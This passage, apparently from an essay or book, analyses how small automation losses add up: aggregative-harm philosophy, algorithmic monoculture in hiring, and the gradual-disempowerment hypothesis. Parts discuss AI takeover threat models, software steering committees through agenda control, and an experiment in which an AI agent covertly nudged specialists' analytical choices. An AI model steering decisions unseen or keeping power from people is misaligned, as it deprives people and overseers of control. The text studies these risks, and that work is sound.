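Suppose that each of Teresa's ten automations saves her $70 a year and takes away some control. She would need at least $20 a year to accept the first loss of control, $40 for the second, $60 for the third, and so on up to $200 for the tenth. These amounts are invented, though economists have estimated what people will pay to keep a decision for themselves. The amounts would plausibly rise if control is like most other goods, which people value more when they have less of them. Someone who still runs nine areas of her life may hardly miss control of a tenth, but she would probably be very reluctant to give up the last one.

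Ten assessors now examine one system each, and each assumes that Teresa is otherwise in full control. Every assessor finds a saving of $70 and a loss of $20, and approves. Together their reports show $700 saved and $200 lost, a gain of $500. But the loss is $20 only for the first system, and each later system adds $20 more than the one before it. The joint loss is 20 + 40 + … + 200, or $1,100, so Teresa ends up $400 a year worse off.

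| Systems adopted | Saved | Control lost | True net result | Net result according to the separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70 | $20 | +$50 | +$50 |
| 3 | $210 | $120 | +$90 | +$150 |
| 4 | $280 | $200 | +$80 | +$200 |
| 6 | $420 | $420 | $0 | +$300 |
| 10 | $700 | $1,100 | −$400 | +$500 |

If the assessors instead consider the systems one at a time, and count what Teresa has already lost, they approve three. They reject the fourth because it would cost her $80 and save her only $70. In general, *n* systems save her 70*n* dollars and cost her 10*n*(*n* + 1), so her net gain is 60*n* − 10*n*². It is largest at three systems, where it is $90.

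The error therefore comes from the fixed baseline. In this example, assessing one system at a time gives the right answer as long as the assessor starts from Teresa's actual situation instead of assuming that nothing else has been automated. Defenders of separate assessment can keep its practical advantages by changing that one assumption, and nobody has to study all 1,013 combinations of her ten systems.

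Updating the baseline is difficult, however, because each assessor has to know what the others have approved, and if ten organisations decide in the same month, none of them will. Teresa also has to remember what full control was like. If she gets used to each loss, she will value the fourth at $20 again, and each later one too, and adoption will continue until she has all ten systems. As in the hospital case, the procedure also favours the systems that are assessed first. A fourth system that saves $75 fails the test, although Teresa would gain $5 by swapping it for one of the three she has.

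Separate assessment can also overstate the harm. Suppose the first loss costs Teresa $100 and each later one costs half as much as the one before, so that all ten together cost just under $200. Ten assessors who each assume she still has full control will find a loss of $100 against a saving of $70 and reject all ten systems, even though the ten together would have left her about $500 better off. An updated baseline does not help, because even the first system fails. Only a joint assessment would find the gain, and it could clear systems that separate assessments would block. Losses may shrink like this when they overlap. If Teresa has already forgotten how to find her way around the city, a second app that chooses her route takes little more from her.

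### Plain sums, reinforcement and thresholds

How far a separate assessment can go wrong depends on how the losses combine. They may form a *plain sum*. If each of ten automated phone menus wastes six minutes of Teresa's week, together they waste an hour, regardless of the order in which they were introduced. Separate assessment can handle this if every six minutes is counted, but people round small losses down to nothing, and a six-minute loss would never be listed in a risk register. If ten organisations each record a loss of zero, their records add up to zero, and the hour is missing because of the rounding rather than the addition.

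Losses *reinforce* one another when the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate ones. Suppose the benefits office closes its public counter, reasoning that claimants can telephone, while another department automates the telephone line, reasoning that claimants can come to the counter. Either change alone would be a nuisance, but together they leave Teresa with nobody to talk to when the software gets her rent wrong. The $70 example is another case, since each loss makes the next one worse. On a larger scale, losses in the economy, culture and the state may also reinforce one another.

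Other losses appear only past a *threshold*. Rowell (2012) explains in *Allocating Pollution* that the human body makes carbon monoxide and uses it to carry nerve signals, and that ordinary exposure does no measurable harm, but a large dose kills. Illich recalled that traffic in Mexico City grew for years while the sky stayed clear, and then smog set in within a couple of years. Shared decisions can have thresholds too. A tenants' association might have thirty members and a quorum of twenty, and members might drift away once an app handles repairs. The first ten departures leave the meeting's powers intact, but the eleventh ends them, even though that tenant did only what the other ten had done.

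Past experience is a fair guide to the next step when losses simply add up, but a poor one when harm begins at a threshold, because ten harmless departures are no evidence about the eleventh. This makes threshold claims easy to abuse, since anyone can say that the harm from automation lies just ahead, and its absence so far will not refute them. Such a claim deserves attention when it comes with a reason to expect a threshold and some idea of where it lies, as with a quorum or the smallest number of callers that justifies keeping staff.

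### Whether a negligible contribution can be wrong

Smuha's definition requires harm to be wrongful, which leaves it unclear how a combined loss could count as harm if no part of it wrongs anyone. Philosophers have worked on that puzzle for decades, mostly with examples about pollution and torture. According to Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* (1995), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined "accumulative harm" as harm that many people's actions cause together, although no single person's action would be enough to cause it. For example, exhaust from a city full of cars may make people ill even though no single car emits enough to do so.

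Kernohan argues that rights work well for dealing with one polluter but poorly for dealing with thousands. A pedestrian may have a right not to be harmed by any individual driver, and no driver violates it, even though their combined exhaust does harm. Kernohan would instead start from the pedestrian's interest in clean air and regulate the total. Kernohan's 1998 book extends the idea to culture, arguing that messages about who deserves what can damage people's self-respect and their knowledge of what is good, and that the damage is too diffuse for them to notice. This kind of harm is closer to the loss of agency than pollution is, but it is also more disputed, because chemists can measure exhaust while people disagree deeply about which messages do damage. Kernohan wants a liberal state to take a strong role in reforming culture, which many liberals would regard as a threat to people's choice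 of their own ends.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the most famous version of the puzzle. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and every turn increases the victim's pain by too little to notice, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit held that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. One explanation is that imperceptible harms are still harms. Another is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Parfit thought the second explanation less controversial.

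Vance (2025), writing about climate change, finds it implausible that a harm could be imperceptible, and argues that no individual's greenhouse gas emissions cause any harm. On this view, the danger comes from large groups of molecules, much as oil is slimy although no molecule of it is. If that is right, a company could truthfully say that its own software reduces nobody's agency. But a property of a group must first appear at some group size. Chemists have found that water needs about 275 molecules to form the crystal structure of ice, so one more molecule can make the difference even though no molecule is icy by itself.

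Kagan (2011) builds a general answer on this thought. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order. A shopper who doesn't know whether her purchase will be the trigger has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order of 25 chickens, so on average she is responsible for one. Kagan thinks the torturers' case works the same way. If the victim reports no pain at the start and agony at the end, some turn of the switch must have changed the report, and every torturer risks being the one who makes that turn. In Teresa's case, suppose one of the ten systems will trigger a loss worth $1,000, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each system then carries an expected loss of $100, more than the $70 it saves, although nine of the ten will turn out to be harmless.

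Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that there may be no such turn. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, and pain may likewise have no sharp boundaries. A victim might describe the same setting differently on different days, so a changed report would not prove that the pain had changed. Without a triggering turn, there is no probability to multiply. Nefsky later argued that even an act that makes no difference by itself can help to bring about an outcome, and that people can have reason to do or avoid it.

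Each position fits some of the losses from automation. Kagan's reasoning works where organisations act at a threshold, as when a supplier closes its telephone line once calls fall below a set number. Even then, it only works if customers do not know whether the threshold has been crossed, because a customer who knows that the line has already closed cannot trigger the closure. Nefsky's doubts are more persuasive for a skill that fades over years, because it is hard to believe that any single delegation marks the point at which the skill is lost.

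Warren Quinn's "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990) describes a man whose own choices harm him. He wears a device with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always has reason to take the money. Although he consented to every increase, at the high settings he is in such pain that he would gladly give back his whole fortune to return to zero.

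Updating the baseline does not help Quinn's self-torturer either. Every week he takes full account of the pain he already has, and one more step still looks worthwhile. Updating stopped Teresa after three losses because she could feel that the fourth was larger than the first. If she could not feel the difference, she would need Quinn's solution, which is to decide in advance how far to go and keep to that plan even when the next step looks attractive. An assessor could do something similar by comparing a person's whole situation, every few years, with her situation before the first step.

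The lender differs from the torturers, who give their victims nothing and know what their combined actions will do, because it gives Teresa a cheaper loan and may know nothing about her other nine systems. Blame becomes more plausible once a company learns of the joint effect and could easily avoid adding to it. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, an article in political theory, treats climate change, gentrification and excessive financial risk as problems with a common structure. It recommends that people organise with others to deal with them rather than rely only on individual restraint. A government can limit total exhaust without accusing any driver of wrongdoing. The philosophical dispute matters more to a court that has to decide what share of the damage one company should pay for.

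### Accumulating gains and agency recovered elsewhere

An obvious objection is that gains accumulate too. Kahn himself later chaired the US Civil Aeronautics Board and helped deregulate the airlines. The Cato Institute's *Alfred Kahn, 1917-2010* gives him much of the credit for a $100 return fare from Washington to Massachusetts, for a weekend trip that would have been an unthinkable luxury in the author's youth. Many small savings on fares added up to a freedom to travel that most people had never had.

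Gains can have thresholds as well. Teresa can do little with $70, but $700 might pay for a bookkeeping course. If the course is worth $1,200 to her, the ten automations leave her $100 ahead instead of $400 behind. A critic who assesses the losses jointly but the gains one by one therefore makes the same mistake as the ten assessors, in the opposite direction.

The objection is correct, but it is a reason to assess gains and losses together, not to go back to assessing each system alone. The gains may not keep pace with the losses. An extra $70 usually matters less to someone who has already saved $630, unless it is the last $70 they need for something like the course. Money also cannot always buy back what people have lost. If every energy supplier has closed its telephone line, Teresa can't spend her $700 on a supplier that answers.

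Another objection is that people recover agency elsewhere. Someone who no longer plans routes or compares prices has more time to sing in a choir, raise a child or run for the council. Measuring only what she has handed over would then exaggerate her loss. People often do recover agency this way, and a joint assessment that left it out would be badly incomplete.

Tocqueville anticipated and rejected a version of this reply. He argued that citizens who depend on the state for everything else cannot keep up their ability to think and act for themselves by voting now and then, and will eventually choose their representatives badly too. He thought other remedies could work, and recommended local bodies of private citizens, associations of all sorts, a free press and strong courts, most of which give people regular practice in managing something together. On his view, people might recover some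 of the agency they lose to automation if they spend the time it saves at a residents' association, but probably not if they spend it on a news feed.

Recovery also has to restore the same part of agency that was reduced. Singing in a choir gives Teresa a goal of her own and a skill, but it does not help her contest a benefits decision, whereas a claimants' group might. She can often make up the loss from the four systems she uses by choice on her own, but when others make decisions about her, she needs some way to influence those decisions or somewhere else to turn.

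As automation spreads, people have fewer other areas in which to practise deciding things and fewer other places to turn. When software handles two of the ten areas of Teresa's life, she can still practise making decisions in the other eight. When it handles all ten, she has none left, so the objection that she can decide things elsewhere weakens with each area automated. Having somewhere else to turn also helps her only if it is different from the place she left. If one employer's software rejects her application, she can try another employer, but that will do her little good if the second employer uses the same software.

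## When many organisations use the same automated system

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same decision system or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Algorithmic monoculture is already common in hiring. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue used the screening firm HireVue (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*). The difference between separate and joint assessment is easier to measure here than elsewhere, because researchers can count the people whom every organisation turns down.

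### One arbitrary refusal and ten identical ones

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in 2022 that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. Suppose a manager interviews only applicants who wear purple shoelaces. A good applicant in black laces loses a chance, but the rule's main fault is that it serves the manager's own interests badly, and the manager doesn't owe it to applicants to run the business well. The applicant would have a real complaint if the manager had promised to go by qualifications or used the rule to keep out a racial minority, but that complaint would be about the broken promise or the discrimination rather than the arbitrariness.

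Now suppose every employer adopts the shoelace rule, so the applicant can't find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman hold that shutting someone out of employment or credit requires a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that predicts good work has a justification in its usefulness to employers, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough. They therefore object to the scale of the exclusion, and their objection weakens when fewer organisations share the rule or when less is at stake. It resembles the argument about accumulative harm, except that each refusal here is a noticeable loss in itself.

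Software can spread such rules without anyone intending it. If the few graduates of one college in a system's training data happened to be poor employees, the system may mark down every later graduate of that college. Rival vendors' systems can learn the same rule if they are trained on the same data. Creel and Hellman propose making decisions less uniform. Several models often perform about equally well but make mistakes about different people, so a vendor could choose among them at random for each decision. A good applicant whom one model overlooks would then usually pass another employer's screening, and employers would lose little or nothing.

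### Ten employers with the same error rate

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and a qualified woman applies to all ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one system that always gives the same answer, one rejection means all ten reject her, so the chance is one in five. If there are several systems, each shared by several employers, the chance falls in between.

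| Independent systems among the ten employers | Each employer's error rate | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 5 | 20% | 1 in 3,125 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 in 25 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 in 5 |

Even the total number of mistakes is the same in every row. If 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, they receive about 2,000 wrongful rejections. With ten independent systems, these fall on roughly 890 people, nearly all of whom pass at several other employers. With one shared system, 200 people receive ten rejections each.

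An auditor who examines one employer will find an error rate of 20% whether the employers share one system or use separate ones, however careful the audit. Adding up ten such audits doesn't help, because the total number of rejections is also the same. The number of people rejected by every employer can differ, but to find it someone has to follow the same applicants from one employer to the next.

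### Rejection rates among real and invented applicants

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues raised the question in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which showed that machine-learning systems built from shared components can produce more uniform outcomes. In 2023, Toups and colleagues reported uniform outcomes among systems already in use. The 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues was the first to follow real applicants across employers that used the same hiring vendor.

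The vendor, pymetrics, screened people with online games. It built its models by comparing how a client's current employees played with how other people played. The researchers obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The models classed 42% of applications as not recommended. The researchers treated this as rejection because an average position drew 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could read.

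Among the more than 35,000 people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each application had independently carried a 42% risk of failure, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, compared with roughly one in 6,000 by the same calculation. These chance figures are approximate because some positions were stricter than others, but the real rates were also significantly higher than the study's own baseline, which allows for that. The 4% figure, however, rests on only 522 people, about 20 of whom received no recommendation.

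For most people, the shared vendor made the job search longer but not hopeless. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each person. But applicants who kept to a plausible range of positions would need 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study could not measure how good the applicants were, so some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the work. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if employers decided independently. This suggests that employers without a common vendor disagree more. But Kline and colleagues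 designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and competent employers will often agree about the weak ones, so the comparison probably overstates the vendor's effect.

The pymetrics records also contain a case where separate assessment worked better. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. No racial group fell below that line when all positions were pooled, but Black applicants fell below it in about 11% of individual positions. An auditor who pools the data can miss discrimination that an audit of each position would find.

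Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem either. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested language models from ten developers. Each model read a job vacancy and two invented profiles, and chose one person to call back. The study counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. If the models' preferences were as unrelated as ten coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The base versions, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6%, and the versions trained further to work as assistants excluded 17.3%.

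Most of this increase came from closer agreement about skills, degrees and the like, which employers would want. But the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, and the finished models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The profiles were synthetic and the models fairly small, so we can't infer from these figures how many people real employers exclude. They do suggest that using models from ten developers doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

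### How a more accurate system can make hiring worse

Monoculture may also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining person on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it might have found someone the algorithm underrated.

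Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each of two firms does best to adopt the same hiring algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Adoption can therefore benefit each firm when assessed separately and still leave both worse off. Updating the baseline after one firm adopts the algorithm doesn't reveal this joint loss, because adopting it is still the other firm's best choice.

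The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing improves hiring if the algorithm is much more accurate than the human recruiters, and it makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes from a related model that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. These models measure the quality of the people hired, not what happens to those whom every firm rejects.

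### Fixed numbers of jobs and shared human prejudices

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the most thorough defence of shared systems in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model. Hedden and Raghavan point out that calculations like the one about ten employers hold the pass mark fixed. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whatever software the firms use, although a shared ranking can change which ten. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm moves down the same list.

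For jobs, this reply is largely right, and it makes the one-in-five figure much less alarming. It is less convincing for credit, because a lender can often lend to everyone who clears its threshold, and refusing one good borrower doesn't automatically mean another gets a loan.

A shared system might still leave out the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, but someone whom nobody hires has no recent work to show. Hedden and Raghavan consider a similar problem perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. A system that always picks whoever looks best now never tries the people it has underrated, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake. In their simulations, several systems that learned separately identified the better of two options more reliably than one shared system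 did.

Another reply is that human recruiters don't make independent mistakes either. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. Suppose ten human recruiters each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If they all reject the same 5% because of shared biases, and their other mistakes are independent, all ten will reject about one qualified applicant in 20. If all their mistakes were independent, that figure would be one in ten million. Shared software that wrongly rejected 20% would exclude four times as many people as the recruiters with shared biases, but software that wrongly rejected only 4% would exclude fewer.

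The choice between shared software and separate human recruiters depends on whether the software's error rate is lower than the share of good applicants whom every human recruiter would have rejected. Nobody seems to have measured both for the same jobs. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between companies, which suggests that an applicant who met it at one company often had a better chance at another.

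A shared system's biases may also be easier to find and correct than those of many separate recruiters, and the system could combine many opinions. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, a single system that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people. Firms with independent estimates did almost as well, and an ordinary shared system did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that it is unclear whether anyone could build the combined system in practice, since someone would have to pay for all the separate estimates.

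### Trying again after a refusal

Monoculture affects agency partly by changing what a person can do after a refusal. A rejected applicant can usually improve her application before she tries the next employer, but this is pointless if that employer uses her old score. Hedden and Raghavan regard that as a caricature of monoculture, since a good system would respond to things people can change, such as their education. They add that a patchwork of systems favours applicants with the time and money to apply widely. Common standards can also give people more options. If half of all colleges accept one entrance exam and half accept another, a student who can prepare for only one exam can apply to twice as many colleges when they all accept both.

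What pymetrics did was close to this caricature. It stored each applicant's game results and reused them whenever she applied to another of its clients within 330 days. The models weighed the results differently, so another employer might still accept her, but she could not improve her results by practising during that period. Where it applies, the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision would help her challenge one refusal at a time, but she would not learn from it that the same system was used in the others.

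### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether people can jointly challenge a vendor that many employers use. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He alleges that Workday's screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

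On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group of applicants suing over age discrimination. It also opposed wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing on the age group is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

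Workday's defence amounts to a case for separate assessment. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions, two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer switches them on and configures them. If so, people who applied to 100 employers using Workday may have faced many different systems, and their chances would be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. Mobley's claims concern only race, sex, age and disability, so even if he wins, someone whom every employer rejects because of her college or an accident in the training data would generally have no case under the same laws.

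## How losses in one area can cause losses in others

A shared hiring system can shut someone out of work because every employer gets the same answer about them. Losses can also spread between areas that have no software in common. When the energy supplier that employed Teresa automated its telephone line, she lost her wage, and she and her colleagues could no longer put pressure on the company by striking. She now depends more on a benefit whose rules she can influence only by voting, and a news feed chooses what she reads about political parties. If millions of people end up in her position, the government collects less tax from wages and has less reason to keep workers on its side. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that, as AI replaces people's participation in the economy, culture and the state, they lose influence over all three in this way, step by step, until they cannot get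 it back.

### Why institutions need people

The best-known statement of the hypothesis is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They first observe that institutions serve people at least moderately well, partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, buying, suing and complaining. Institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them. A company needs staff and customers with money to spend, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a newspaper needs readers. A ruler who cares only about revenue still has a reason to keep the population healthy enough to work, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd limit what the ruler can order.

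AI could remove the need that companies and governments have for people. Earlier machines took over some kinds of work, and people moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens if AI can eventually do nearly everything that employers pay people for, including management, and do it more cheaply. Companies would then need few staff, and governments could raise their revenue from firms that AI runs and use security software to carry out orders that people might refuse. Citizens would still have their votes and legal rights, but they would have to rely on these alone, without the influence they had when companies and governments depended on them.

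Nobody has to want this outcome, because competition penalises whoever holds back from automating. If one energy supplier keeps its telephone staff and charges €5 a year more, some of its customers will leave for a cheaper, automated rival. A bank whose managers read every loan application takes days to give an answer that other banks give in seconds. A government that slows automation may worry about falling behind its neighbours. Like the two firms that adopt the same hiring algorithm, each supplier, bank or government may do best to automate regardless of what the others do.

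Competition may start to work this way well before AI can run anything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win by being more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than the work it displaces, important work moves away from those values even though people are still nominally doing it.

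The argument also doesn't require any AI system to disobey. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of Kulveit's, said in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. Every system could then pass its own safety test, so gradual disempowerment is an extreme case of what separate assessment can miss. Duvenaud put the chance of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. This is his personal judgement, and no such number can be calculated from the argument.

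### Feedback between the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy would spread to politics and culture. Losses confined to the economy would be easier to repair, since a government could tax the gains from automation and share them out. But as wages shrink, the owners of automated firms have relatively more to spend on lobbying and campaigns. A government that listens to them more closely has less reason to tax automation or protect jobs, so wages shrink further. Culture affects both the economy and politics, because people work out what to demand from employers and governments by reading, watching and talking. If AI systems write and select most of what people read, and increasingly do the talking too, people may stop demanding things they would once have insisted on.

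*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper that builds on this argument, treats culture as the start of the loop. In its account, distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to poor economic regulation. That speeds up AI adoption, which distorts culture further. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper claims that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. It cites only one work for this claim, from 2014, which is too early to settle what the algorithms did over the following decade. The links in the loop are plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how strong they are.

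The total loss depends heavily on how strongly losses in one area cause losses in others. Suppose automation directly reduces people's influence by 10 points on some scale, and each loss causes further losses half as large in other areas. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which comes to 20 points. In general, if each loss causes further losses *r* times as large, the total is 10/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 100 points. If *r* is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

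Reinforcing feedback can therefore lead to either a moderate, lasting loss or total disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that *r* is greater than zero. Their conclusion follows only if the direct loss is very large or *r* is close to 1, and nobody has measured either. It isn't even clear that influence over a parliament and influence over a film industry can be measured on the same scale.

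### Collapse and quiet loss

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition requires a single decisive event and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum", so it rules out cumulative harm. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, objects that this overlooks a second route to existential catastrophe, and distinguishes two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, the risk lies in abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a harmless-sounding goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

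Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations. A country could probably cope with a serious cyberattack on its banks if people trusted official announcements, and it could live with widespread distrust if the banks kept working. But the same attack in a country where distrust was already widespread might start a panic that nobody can stop. This is a threshold effect, and Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say where the threshold lies.

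Gradual disempowerment also builds up from small steps, but it needs no trigger and no collapse. Shops could stay full and trains could run on time while people lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think it might still end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources, and institutions that no longer need people might put those resources to other uses. Power cuts and bank failures would be warning signs of Kasirzadeh's collapse, but they might become rarer during gradual disempowerment as automated institutions took over from human ones.

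Permanence is the hardest part to show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence for the transfer of authority to AI, the erosion of human agency and the loss of any realistic way to restore it. A city that lets software set its bus timetable has transferred authority, but it can recover most of what it has lost as long as it can hire planners and switch the software off next year.

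### Counting who can decide

In a formal model that RAND published in April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux try to track this kind of loss through decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a choice. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Suppose five councillors oversee Teresa's benefits office and need three votes to pass a motion. Sixteen groups are decisive (the ten possible trios, the five groups of four and all five together), but only the trios are minimal.

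Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human. The table applies these three metrics to the committee.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Minimal coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, three votes needed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two people leave, two votes needed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
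| Software takes two of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Software takes three of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Five people, software sets the agenda | 10 | 3 | 10 |

*Fewer people decide.* A council that has bought software to prepare its cases doesn't replace two councillors who retire. Everyone left is human, so the council's composition shows no loss, but two people can now settle what used to take three, and if only one member remained, she would decide alone.

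*Software gets votes.* With software in two seats, only one of the ten trios consists only of people, as before. Councillors lose more influence if both seats use the same model and always vote alike, because the three people can then outvote the software only if they all agree. Suppose that the software and each councillor are equally likely to vote for or against a motion, independently of one another. The result then matches the software's vote 87.5% of the time. It matches each councillor's vote 62.5% of the time, down from about 69% when all five members were human.

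If the same model takes a third seat, it holds three of the five and wins every vote. People still belong to nine of the ten possible groups of three, so someone who checked only for human members would find them in nearly every group, even though their votes no longer affect the result.

*Software sets the agenda.* The council again has five members, who must decide whether the benefits office keeps its public counter, keeps its telephone line, or closes both and relies on an app. Two councillors prefer the counter, then the telephone, then the app. Two prefer the telephone, then the app, then the counter. One prefers the app, then the counter, then the telephone. The counter beats the telephone by three votes to two, the telephone beats the app by four to one, and the app beats the counter by three to two.

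The winner therefore depends on the order of voting, and if the councillors vote honestly, the option that comes last always wins. If software puts the counter against the telephone line first, and the winner against the app, the app wins, although four of the five councillors prefer the telephone line. The order doesn't change the coalition counts in the table. Software could also leave the telephone line off the list, and Boudreaux points out that people can't object to the absence of an option they have never heard of.

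In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give evidence that software can steer a decision even when it has no vote. They had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent that, unknown to them, leaned at random towards one of two defensible options. The specialists followed the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, and only 15% of them mentioned the agent at all when asked to justify their choices. The agent's random leans therefore settled much of the analysis, although more than half of the specialists rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Because both options were reasonable, this doesn't show that the specialists decided badly.

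### The end state and participation thresholds

The end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Together its members can settle everything, and nobody can settle anything without all of them. Power is then concentrated, but whether human agency has been lost depends on who the members are. A committee that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, made up of everybody on it. It differs from a committee in which software decides everything in who belongs to that coalition.

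In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would be in control and would have to agree to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to use that power. And removing AI from many decision-making bodies at once would be costly and complicated. Only the last two reasons apply to a council that still has the legal power to cancel its software contract, but they could be enough to keep it from cancelling.

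For areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider *participation thresholds*, which set a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. The exact wording would matter. With software in two of its five seats, the committee satisfies a rule that every decisive coalition must include a person, but breaks a rule that every one must have a human majority, because three of the ten trios contain only one person. Neither rule would prevent agenda control, so Moon and Boudreaux also want evaluations of which alternatives reach the people who decide, and want organisations to test whether they could still return decisions to people.

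Boudreaux suggests other signs to watch over time, including how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide and how many tasks the system handles. These signs are useful but ambiguous. A benefits officer may stop overriding the software because she has given up checking it, or because it has stopped making mistakes. An auditor could find out which by inserting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many she catches.

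The model depends on identifying who decides and by what rule, so it suits a committee, a court or a parliament better than a market. No coalition voted to close the railway to Ithaca, for example, and most of Teresa's ten areas have no committee. The model covers only one part of agency, having a say in shared decisions, and it doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The mathematics shows that an end state exists, but not how likely any society is to reach it. It can therefore help people notice gradual disempowerment, but it can't confirm the economic and political argument behind it.

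### Whether owners and voters keep their power

People don't need to work to have economic power. Pensioners live partly on shares, and if AI makes companies more profitable, their shareholders can spend more. Widely spread ownership could in principle replace wages as a source of income and influence. But Teresa owns no shares, and unless somebody gives her some, businesses that don't need her labour have little reason to produce what she wants.

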